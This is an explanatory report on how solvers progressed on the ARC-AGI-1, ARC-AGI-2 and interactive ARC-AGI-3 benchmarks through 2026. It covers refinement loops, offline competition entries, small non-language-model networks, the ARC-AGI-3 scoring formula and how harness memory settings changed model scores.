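*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that Berman scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 with Grok 4. Pang scored 77.1% and 26.0%. Berman's loop almost doubled Grok 4's own score on ARC-AGI-2, at about $30 per task. Pang's cost about $4 and scored only 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points lower, so his library seems to have saved much repeated work.

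Poetiq, an AI company, then built a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize found that the loop raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to about $31 per task. The model's weights did not change, so the gain came from the software and the extra computation. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at around $60 per task.

Johan Land's solver took the record in February 2026. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a score of 72.9% on the semi-private tasks at $38.99 per task. The system generates many candidate answers, then compares the reasoning behind them to decide which to submit. Comparing the reasoning can help it choose between candidates that fit the demonstrations equally well.

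ARC Prize had predicted that companies would build such methods into their own models, and the prices fit that prediction. In December 2025, about a week after Poetiq's result, GPT-5.2 Pro matched Poetiq's score without any outside loop, reaching 54.2% at $15.72 per task, about half of Poetiq's cost. IntuitionLabs lists 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February and 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March, both well above Land's result. Outside loops also improved, and a system from the AI company Imbue that combined an evolutionary loop with Gemini 3.1 reached 95.1%.

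| Date | System | Main method | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | o3 preview, lower compute | Reasoning | About 4% (estimate) | About $200 (estimate) |
| September 2025 | Pang | Refinement loop | 26.0% | About $4 |
| September 2025 | Berman, with Grok 4 | Refinement loop | 29.4% | About $30 |
| December 2025 | NVARC | Test-time training | 24.03% (private set) | $0.20 |
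| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Reasoning | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq, with Gemini 3 Pro | Refinement loop | 54% | About $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Reasoning | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| February 2026 | Land | Search with judges | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Reasoning | 90.4% | |
| By November 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | Reasoning | 42.4% | $0.45 |

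The last row shows how quickly the price of a given level of performance fell. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model small enough to run on a single large graphics chip, scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 had a year earlier, at about a fifth of the cost.

ARC Prize explains the progress by saying that reasoning models can reliably handle a kind of task if they have enough knowledge of the area and the task provides feedback that a computer can check. ARC's demonstration pairs provide the feedback. The knowledge has to come from training, which may have included a lot of practice on ARC-like material.

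### Reasoning offline

The competition systems could not use commercial models, and they had 12 hours on four L4 graphics chips to attempt 240 hidden tasks. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes an effort to run Qwen3.8-27B within these limits.

The model produced about 490 tokens per second, or about 21 million in 12 hours. That allowed about 62,000 tokens for each of the roughly 340 test inputs. A single o3 attempt had used slightly fewer than that, so the system had time for one long attempt at each input but not two.

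The system's results depended heavily on how it used those tokens. In tests on public tasks, the researchers stopped the model's reasoning at 64,000 tokens and made it answer. When the model finished before the limit, 109 of its 176 answers were correct (62%), compared with 14 of 168 (8%) when it reached the limit. Harder tasks take longer to reason about, so the cut-off is not the only reason for the difference. Raising the limit to 88,000 tokens for each of two attempts did not work, because the system ran out of time before it reached many of the inputs. It scored 18.89% on the semi-private tasks.

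Qwen also lost points because it sometimes produced its end-of-turn marker while still listing the rows of a grid, which left the answer empty. On a small set of tasks at the low reasoning setting, this happened in 11 of 26 attempts. Blocking the marker during reasoning raised the number of correctly solved inputs from five to eight out of 13. The model could already solve the extra three, but they would have been scored as failures.

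The final version gave every input a first attempt of up to 56,000 tokens, made shorter second attempts as time allowed, and checked programs against the demonstrations. It scored 44.03%, up from 26.81% in the researchers' first full run at the high reasoning setting. They had also trained the model on 1,036 examples of its own successful reasoning, but the first run after that training scored 28.19%, so nearly all the improvement came from changes to the software and the schedule.

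The researchers got their best result, 56.67%, with a larger Qwen model. It has 125 billion parameters and is fast because it uses only 6 billion of them for each token, but all of them take up memory. The researchers removed more than 40% of the model's specialised components, mainly those that contributed least, and used the freed memory to work on more puzzles at once. They also gave the model a tool for checking its programs.

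### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize announced the competition results on 4 December 2026. Four teams had scored above 85% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, compared with NVARC's 24.03% the year before. Tufa Labs came second. The private and semi-private tasks are closely matched in difficulty, so Chen's offline system did about as well as Claude Opus 5 had in July.

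According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026 was the last year for this version, so the top score would win the grand prize. Faisal reports that Chen received roughly $450,000 for the top score and a paper award, and that the four teams above 85% shared another $150,000. The contest had grown from 15,154 entries in 2025 to 98,208, submitted by 8,466 teams across the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 competitions. More entrants meant more ideas and more chances of an exceptional result, but luck can hardly explain why four separate teams scored above 85%.

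In December 2025, ARC Prize argued that accuracy on the static puzzles was mainly an engineering problem, while efficiency still required new scientific ideas. A year later, offline systems had reached the accuracy target within the efficiency limits. Whether this took a new idea or better engineering depends on how those systems work.

Faisal credits the 2026 results as a whole to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", but neither Faisal nor EconoTimes explains Chen's method. Symbolic reasoning could mean a language model writing programs or a search program combining handmade rules, and test-time adaptation could involve a language model or a small network that has never processed any text. The competition's limits rule out only a model that runs on a company's servers. Chen's score therefore shows that a system running on four modest graphics chips can solve these puzzles, but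 it is not yet evidence about language models.

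## Solvers that are not language models

Several narrow systems also solve a substantial share of ARC tasks. Some search through combinations of hand-written rules, and others are small neural networks trained only on grids. A task that one of these systems can solve evidently doesn't require general knowledge or skill with language.

### Searching for a rule

Icecuber, the winner of the 2020 competition, wrote a set of simple grid operations by hand, and a program that searched by brute force for combinations that turned the demonstration inputs into their outputs. For example, "keep the largest shape" might take three operations.

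The computation this method needs grows quickly with the length of the rule. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 combinations of two steps and a million of three, which a computer can check easily, but ten billion of five.

The program requires no training. Its knowledge of shapes and symmetry comes from its author, who could study the public tasks before choosing its operations. It solved about 20% of the private tasks in ARC-AGI-1. In later tests on semi-private tasks, *ARC AGI 2* reports 17.0% on the first version and 1.6% on the second, or about two tasks out of 120. This drop suggests that the designers of ARC-AGI-2 largely succeeded in excluding tasks that brute force could solve. But Claude 3.7, a language model allowed a modest amount of reasoning, fell from 21.2% to 0.9% on the same tests, so such a drop is not evidence of which method a solver used.

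A more selective search does better on the second version. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It evolves candidate rules for each task, using hand-written pattern-matchers based on the core knowledge priors to guide which ones it tries.

AlexNot prefers the rule that describes the data most compactly, counting both the length of the rule and the errors it makes. "Keep the largest shape" is short and reproduces all three outputs of the invented task exactly, while a program that stored the outputs would be much longer. The shortcut "keep the leftmost shape" also makes no errors and could be just as short, so compression does not rule it out. AlexNot can partly allow for this because it keeps a range of possible answers with estimated probabilities.

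AlexNot scored 13.33% on the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of processor time per task at a cost of $0.000035. Case and Danger compare this with the top three scores of the 2025 competition, the lowest of which was 12.64%. The competition scores came from private tasks, but AlexNot's developers could examine the public tasks while they worked.

They also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the 2025 winner, and scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The released version of NVARC scores about 29% by itself, so AlexNot seems to have added only two or three percentage points. AlexNot may solve mostly the same hidden tasks as NVARC, or do worse on hidden tasks than on public ones.

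### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a neural network with 27 million parameters from Sapient, an AI company in Singapore. Its developers reported a score of about 41% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested HRM on the semi-private tasks for *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, the network scored 32%, between two commercial language models, Claude 3.7 (21.2%) and o3-mini (34.5%). Poggio Lab at MIT compared HRM's public-task score with the language models' semi-private scores in a blog post that placed HRM ahead of both. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%.

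HRM trains on each demonstration pair as a separate example, with a label that identifies the task, whereas a person or a language model sees the pairs together. The software creates up to 1,000 variants of each task by rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping colours, and gives each variant its own label. After training, the network receives only a test input and its label, so everything it has learned about the rule must be in its weights.

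The network therefore cannot attempt a task whose label it has not trained on. For the official test, it first had to train on the demonstration pairs of the hidden tasks, so the run on 100 tasks took more than nine hours and cost $148.50. This is a form of test-time training that does not start from a pretrained language model.

The developers attributed HRM's results to its design, which has two connected modules, one for slow planning and one for fast, detailed work. ARC Prize tested this by replacing the modules with an ordinary transformer (the type of neural network used in language models) of the same size. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM's score without any tuning for the purpose.

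Running the network in a loop mattered much more. After each pass, the network produces a draft of the output grid and either stops or revises it. Allowing one revision raised the score by 13 percentage points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but given only one at test time beat a network trained with a single pass by more than 15 points.

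HRM trains on the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks but not on the correct test outputs, so to get a point it still has to apply what it learned from the demonstrations to a new grid. The foundation's summary is therefore misleading when it attributes most of HRM's performance to "memorizing solutions to the specific tasks used at evaluation time". The nine-point gap between HRM's public and semi-private scores is fairly large, but just within the ten-point limit that Chollet and colleagues used in 2024 to identify overfitting. The foundation also notes that the two sets differ in difficulty, and that a badly overfitted model might have dropped to 10% or less.

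### Smaller recursive networks

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces the two modules with a single network of 7 million parameters. TRM stores a draft answer and working notes, both as numbers. It updates the notes several times using the puzzle and the current draft, then uses the notes to revise the draft, and repeats this up to 16 times. Chollet and colleagues report scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Both appear to come from public evaluation tasks, although ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* labels the second "Public Train". Like HRM, TRM trains on the demonstration pairs of the tasks it must solve.

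The figure of 7 million excludes the numbers the model learns for its task labels. According to *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a blog post by the developer Vakde, these number more than 100 million, which makes TRM somewhat like a lookup table. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, also questioned how much of TRM's performance came from its recursive design rather than from task-specific knowledge or extra computation at test time.

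Later versions improved on TRM, partly through more training. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 with a similarly structured network. It also cites a larger recursive model, URM, that scored 53.8% and 16.0% with a single attempt per test input after training for twice as long. In Trelis' *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training*, doubling TRM's training time and adding generated examples from RE-ARC raised its score on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks from about 8% to about 15%. Trelis changed both at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

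### Learning from a single puzzle

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, uses far less data than any of these networks. For each task, it trains a new, randomly initialized network of 76,000 parameters on that task alone. It does not search through a list of candidate rules.

Like AlexNot, CompressARC looks for a compact description, but it adjusts the weights of a network instead of writing a program. Training rewards the network for reproducing the given grids and penalises it for the amount of information it needs to do so. Storing every cell separately would incur a large penalty, so training favours a network that exploits regularities shared by the demonstration pairs. The system then uses those regularities to fill in the missing test output.

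Chollet and colleagues report that CompressARC solves 20% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card, and 4% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-2. They call the generalisation of such a compact network "remarkable". The foundation gave the work third prize in its 2025 paper competition, which TRM won.

### Treating the puzzles as images

Other researchers treated ARC as a computer vision problem. *Solving ARC with a Vision Transformer* (2025) describes how Kaiming He and others used a vision transformer, a network designed for images. The network divides a picture into small squares and tracks each one's position in two dimensions, so cells that touch vertically stay close together, unlike in a text prompt.

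Vakde's transformer, which does not use recursion, scored 44% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, about the same as TRM. When Vakde replaced the three position coordinates for each cell with a single number for the cell's place in a sequence, the score fell to 24%. Removing the information that identifies each task also reduced the score to 24%.

Training the model from scratch took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Training it and running it on all 400 tasks cost 67 cents in total. An earlier version, which Vakde described in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, had scored 27.5% for about $2. The new model also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

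Some critics accused Vakde of training on the test, because the model learns from the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks. Vakde replies that the correct test outputs stayed hidden and that learning from the demonstrations is the whole purpose of ARC, which is a good answer to the accusation of cheating. Vakde partly accepts another criticism, that the model trains on all the evaluation tasks at once, while a person taking the test must handle each new task as it comes.

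When Vakde trained the model on each task separately, its score fell from 44% to 20%, the same as CompressARC's. More than half of the original score therefore depended on learning from many tasks together.

HRM was originally trained on 960 tasks: 400 from the public training set, 160 from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation tasks. When ARC Prize trained it on only the evaluation tasks, its score fell only from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that HRM gains little from other tasks. But HRM could still learn concepts from some evaluation tasks that helped it solve others. ARC Prize did not try training HRM on one task at a time, though it guessed that the score would be about 21%. If that guess is right, HRM too gets about half its score from training on other tasks.

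### Small networks with more practice

By contrast, the network in *BDH-CQ* (2026) works out the rule from demonstrations that it receives at test time. The paper reports that this network of 150 million parameters solved 29.5% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, using less than a second of computing time per task. Its listed training data excludes the evaluation tasks but includes the public training tasks and several large collections of ARC-like puzzles, some of them private. The network can thus handle a task that it has not trained on, but it has had much more training on similar tasks than HRM or CompressARC.

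In 2026, a model with 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-2 competition, according to Faisal. Despite its name, this leaderboard uses the semi-private tasks. The model scored well above NVARC on the same set, with roughly a fiftieth of the parameters, and came close to what Claude Opus 4.5 had reached a year earlier. Faisal says that the model learned from scratch but doesn't say what data it used. The score would show strikingly efficient learning if the model trained on a few thousand official puzzles, but would mainly reflect practice if it trained on millions of synthetic ones.

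| Solver | What it trains on | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 search program | Nothing | 17.0% semi-private; about 20% private | 1.6% semi-private |
| AlexNot | Nothing | | 13.33% public |
| HRM | ARC and ConceptARC tasks, including the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks | 41% public; 32% semi-private | 2% semi-private |
| TRM | Much the same as HRM | 45% public | 8% public |
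| CompressARC | Only the task it is solving | 20% public | 4% (set not stated) |
| Vakde's transformer | About 1,000 puzzles, including the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks | 44% public | 7% (set not stated) |
| BDH-CQ | ARC training tasks and large collections of similar puzzles | 29.5% public | |
| 76-million-parameter model | Not stated | | 35.69% semi-private |

### Narrow methods or efficient learning?

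These results are a reason not to treat an ARC score as a measure of general ability. HRM cannot hold a conversation, and it can attempt an ARC task only after training on that task's demonstrations. Yet it solved about a third of the semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-1. Those tasks evidently do not require broad intelligence, so another system's success on them is weak evidence that it is broadly intelligent.

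Narrow methods can probably solve a larger share of the tasks than any single score indicates. Vakde found that several runs of the same transformer together solved 55% of the tasks, compared with 44% for one run. Combining different methods may add more, as it did for the 2020 entrants.

The argument is much weaker for ARC-AGI-2, where most of these systems score below 20%. Claude Opus 5 solved about 90% of the semi-private tasks, so it must have solved many that no narrow solver in the table can solve. Even when a narrow system and a language model both solve a task, they may solve it in different ways. The argument would be stronger if Yi-Chia Chen's winning 2026 system turned out to use a narrow method. Faisal reports that all the winning solutions are open source, so other researchers can check this.

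On a more favourable interpretation, the small networks show the efficient learning that ARC is supposed to reward. HRM and Vakde's transformer learned from roughly a thousand puzzles, while NVARC trained on millions of examples. CompressARC is the best evidence for this view, since it solves a fifth of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks without training on other puzzles.

A system trained on a small dataset may still learn inefficiently in other respects. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* describes training runs of 100,000 epochs, or passes through the data, whereas a person may look at three demonstrations for half a minute. Those repetitions can count as experience in Chollet's formula. Developers also supply their own knowledge when they rotate grids and swap colours, which in effect teaches the network that most rules still work after such changes. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* uses the same technique,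 but Vakde dislikes it and wants to find a way to avoid it.

How narrow these methods are also depends on whether we mean the trained network or the procedure that trained it. Poggio Lab reports that HRM's design also worked on Sudoku and on finding paths through mazes, with about 1,000 training examples. Case and Danger adapted AlexNot to rediscover equations in physics, the life sciences and business from small amounts of noisy data. The learning procedures are more general than we could tell from an ARC score alone, although people still had to set up each one for its new subject. In Chollet's terms, the trained HRM network is only a skill program, and any intelligence belongs to the process that produced it.

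## The interactive version and the 2026 results

In ARC-AGI-3, the solver has to gather its own evidence by playing a small game and seeing what happens, whereas a static puzzle comes with examples chosen to reveal the rule. The best language models scored 0.5% or less on these games in March 2026. By November one had reached 100%, but only with a harness that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

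### Finding out how to play

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions are no advantage. After each action, the player receives a new screen, or a short series of screens if something is moving. *ARC-AGI-3* lists seven actions: five keys, an undo command, and a click on a cell. Each game uses some of these.

The prompt for models is a few sentences long and begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model must choose an action without being told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games' names, such as cd82 and ls20, are codes, because a descriptive name might give away the goal.

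In the game cd82, one key turns a container, another dips it in paint, and the top-left corner of the screen shows a pattern. The player has to discover that the aim is to reproduce the pattern and that the container's direction determines where the paint goes. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game in ARC Prize's tests completed all six levels.

The makers want the games to test four abilities, which cd82 illustrates:

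- **Exploration:** pressing the keys to find out what they do.
- **Modelling:** forming a rule that predicts what the next action will do, such as where the paint will appear.
- **Goal-setting:** guessing that the pattern in the corner is the target, although nobody has said so.
- **Planning and execution:** choosing a series of turns and dips that will produce the pattern, and changing the plan if a step goes wrong.

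The static puzzles mainly test modelling, since they supply the evidence and state the task.

Games have at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones require the player to combine what they learned in earlier levels. Designers are not allowed to use numbers, letters, pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go".

The best entry in a preview competition in summer 2025 was StochasticGoose, by Tufa Labs. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, tried those, and scored 12.58% without a language model. For the full version, the designers also tried to prevent wins by luck. They had a program press keys at random for up to a million steps, and aimed to exclude any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, but allowed some luck on tutorial levels. Random play solves the first level of ls20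 once in 355 attempts.

The test for whether two games are distinct compares the length of one program that solves both with the length of two separate programs. A designer therefore cannot pass off an old game as a new one by changing its colours and shapes, because this would hardly change the program needed to solve it.

### Scoring a level

The official score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives these rules:

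```
level score = (human baseline / moves taken)²,  up to 1.15

game score  = Σ (level number × level score) / Σ level numbers

total score = average of all game scores
```

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 40 moves. A model's score for that level would be:

| Moves taken | Calculation | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | (40/30)² = 1.78, reduced to the maximum | 115% |
| 40 | (40/40)² | 100% |
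| 50 | (40/50)² | 64% |
| 80 | (40/80)² | 25% |
| 200 | (40/200)² | 4% |

Without the square, a model that took twice as many moves as the baseline would get half marks, which the makers thought too generous. To save money, they stop a model once it has used five times the baseline, which is 200 moves in this example. An unfinished level scores zero.

Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 21, or 29%, despite completing half the game. If it gets stuck after the first level, which is the tutorial, it scores less than 5%.

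A game score is capped at 100%, but extra credit from fast levels can make up for a slow one. A model that scored 25% on the third of six levels and 115% on the other five would have a weighted average of 102%, which the cap reduces to 100%. A model can therefore get a perfect score without matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize describes a perfect score as meaning that it did.

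The baseline has changed once. It was originally the number of moves taken by the second-best player on each level, so an unusually lucky run could distort it. On at least one level, players had to make a choice before they knew enough, and a wrong one could rule out the lowest possible move count. In April 2026, ARC Prize replaced this baseline with the median number of moves among people who completed the level, and raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. It reported that the two changes together added about half a percentage point to scores.

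*ARC-AGI-3* calls the new standard the "upper-median" player, while ARC Prize's September post on GPT-6 Astra refers to the median. The two differ only if an even number of people completed the level. If four people took 20, 30, 40 and 60 moves, the ordinary median would be 35, but the scoring rules use the third-lowest count, 40, which makes the standard slightly easier for models to meet.

### What went wrong in the spring

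When the interactive version launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest official score, at 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.1%. If all 55 semi-private games had six levels, a model could score 0.5% by matching the baseline on six tutorial levels and completing no others.

Two months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by newer models that had done no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The researchers wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare these strategies with the models' written reasoning, and checked the agents' findings by hand.

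In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but not how it could help win the game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key apply paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to copy the pattern, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout and cd82 as a game about falling sand. Models also compared games to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and several others. A familiar game can be a useful starting point, but the models inferred a full set of rules from a slight visual resemblance and wasted moves on things the game did not contain.

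Sometimes a model completed a level while acting on a wrong theory of the game. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves on the theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept acting on the same theory and never finished the level. It scored 2.04% for the game, because the first of seven levels carries only 1/28 of the weight.

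Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory early and act on it confidently, even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, often including the right one, but had trouble committing to any of them. In ar25, GPT-5.5 recognised that the movement was mirrored, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi instead of building a plan around reflection.

GPT-5.5 does not normally return its reasoning, so ARC Prize used a special mode that made the model describe its thinking. Its transcripts therefore come from different runs than its official score. All these runs also took place before OpenAI showed how much the official harness could make a model forget, so forgetting may have caused some of the apparent failures to learn.

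### What the harness deleted

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July. OpenAI was surprised, since the same model had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* and solved open problems in mathematics. When its researchers looked at Sol's attempts, they traced much of the confusion to the way the harness handled memory:

1. The model receives a screen, reasons privately about how the game might work, and replies with a move and perhaps a brief note.
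2. The harness keeps the reply but deletes the private reasoning.
3. On the next turn, the model can see its earlier moves and notes, but not the thinking behind them. It has to work out the game again before it can choose a move.
4. Once the conversation reaches the length limit, the harness also deletes the oldest screens and moves. The model then loses evidence that it could have used to work out the rules again.

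The last step can happen within a single level, because the limit allows at most 42 screens and people take about 50 moves to finish the sixth level of the game vc33.

OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The other, called compaction, replaces a long history with a summary instead of deleting the oldest part. With both settings on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as many tokens. It spent less time on each move because it no longer had to reinterpret the game from scratch every turn.

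This result did not show that Sol was better than Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on the semi-private games that month. Under the official harness, Sol had done much worse on those games than on the public ones.

ARC Prize had used a simple harness so that every company's model would face the same conditions and the models' weaknesses would be easy to see. In his response, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet still ruled out test-specific harnesses but accepted general settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its API customers could use. He acknowledged that companies' settings would then differ, but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly.

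Allowing retained reasoning and compaction seems sensible. People who play the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a model that can do the same has no special advantage over them, and neither feature contains information about the games. The case for the stricter harness is that a model can still write notes, and deciding what to write down is a useful ability. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

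Schema, a harness by Zeng and colleagues, is an example of what Chollet wanted to keep out of the official scores. It tells the model to work out a game by deciding which objects and properties matter, writing the rules as a program, checking the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and using the program to plan moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 99%.

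Part of that gain came from repeated attempts. When a game scored below 80, Schema reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Its developers could also study the public games. But Schema did not change the models' weights, so by July the models could evidently write and test the rules of most public games when a harness guided them, though they rarely did so in the official test.

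### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games under both the Standard harness, where a model keeps only its own notes, and the Provider Adapter, which uses the two memory features that OpenAI had recommended in July. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did before each reply. The table gives the score for each run and its cost to the nearest $100:

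| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Under both harnesses, the run with maximum reasoning scored higher and cost less than the run with no reasoning. A likely reason for the lower cost is that a model that doesn't understand a game makes many more moves, and each move requires another request.

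Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with no reasoning under the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning under the Standard harness. If Astra did little or no private reasoning at the no-reasoning setting, the adapter had little reasoning to preserve, so most of the 61-point gain over the Standard harness probably came from its better record of the game.

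Constantin also criticises news reports, including one by the same outlet, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Those scores came from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

That is still an eightfold improvement with the same harness, so the article's title is exaggerated. Astra needed the adapter to get its highest score, but the adapter alone cannot explain that score, because Sol had much the same memory features and scored only 38.3% on the public games, far below 99%.

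### How Astra played

Astra's notes were unusually compact and precise. It invented a shorthand for each game, in which it recorded where things were, how they affected each other and what to do next. In s5i5, a game with parts that extend and retract, it wrote this plan:

```
extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1
```

The numbers 8 and 10 identify parts by colour, and the numbers after "to" give their lengths. Elsewhere in the same game, Astra wrote `rotate=(49,18)`, meaning that the rotation control was at that position on the grid. In another game, it tracked the turn number, its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing.

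Astra's notes contain a step that was often missing in the spring. Opus 4.7 had recorded in cd82 that one key turned the container and another applied paint. Astra connected each control to its effect and then put the effects in the order it needed. Opus 5 had already written notes in this way in July. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, and models had by then solved six of the 25 public games in official tests.

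ARC Prize also gave Astra a separate harness, PRO-LONG, in which it could write and run code. Astra wrote a small set of programs for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. This is close to the procedure that Schema prescribes, but Astra chose its own tools. ARC Prize does not compare these results with people's scores, because the human testers had neither code nor a scratch pad.

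Under the Provider Adapter with maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because a model might need much more exploration than a person to finish a game. It now says that efficiency still separates people from brute-force methods, but that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

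This is a strong result, because the number of moves limits how much evidence a player can gather about an unfamiliar game. But the baseline probably overstates how many moves people need. The testers earned a bonus for each game they completed in a timed session, so they had more reason to save time than moves. People can try a key quickly, while a model can reason at length before each move without lowering its score.

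Astra also cost much more per game than people did. Its best run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize calculates that it paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the $5 bonus if they completed it.

### The end of 2026

Within ten weeks of Astra's result, Google and Anthropic also had models that scored above 97%. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* with the Standard scores that Faisal reported in December.

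| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The best Standard score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in about eight months. The disputed memory features therefore affect how high the latest scores are, but they do not explain most of the improvement.

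OpenAI leads under the Provider Adapter, but Anthropic leads under the Standard harness. Scores are lower under the Standard harness, by about 17 percentage points for Claude Fable 5.2, 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48 for Gemini 4 Argon. The same conditions may not be equally fair to every model. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a long task, so a harness that deletes it may disadvantage them more than others. Claude Fable 5.2's score may also drop less because it is better at taking notes.

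Smaller models have not kept up, even when they are good at the static puzzles:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Mercury 3 Preview (Inception) | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |

Some of these models may have run only under the Standard harness, which would account for part of the difference. But GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under that harness, so the harness alone doesn't explain the smaller models' low scores. Their developers may have had more practice material for the static puzzles than for the games, or the games may require abilities that the smaller models lack. In either case, a high score on ARC-AGI-2 is a poor predictor of a model's score on ARC-AGI-3.

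Small models had different results in the offline competition because entrants could design their own harnesses. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December with 72.56%, and Yi-Chia Chen came second. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize.

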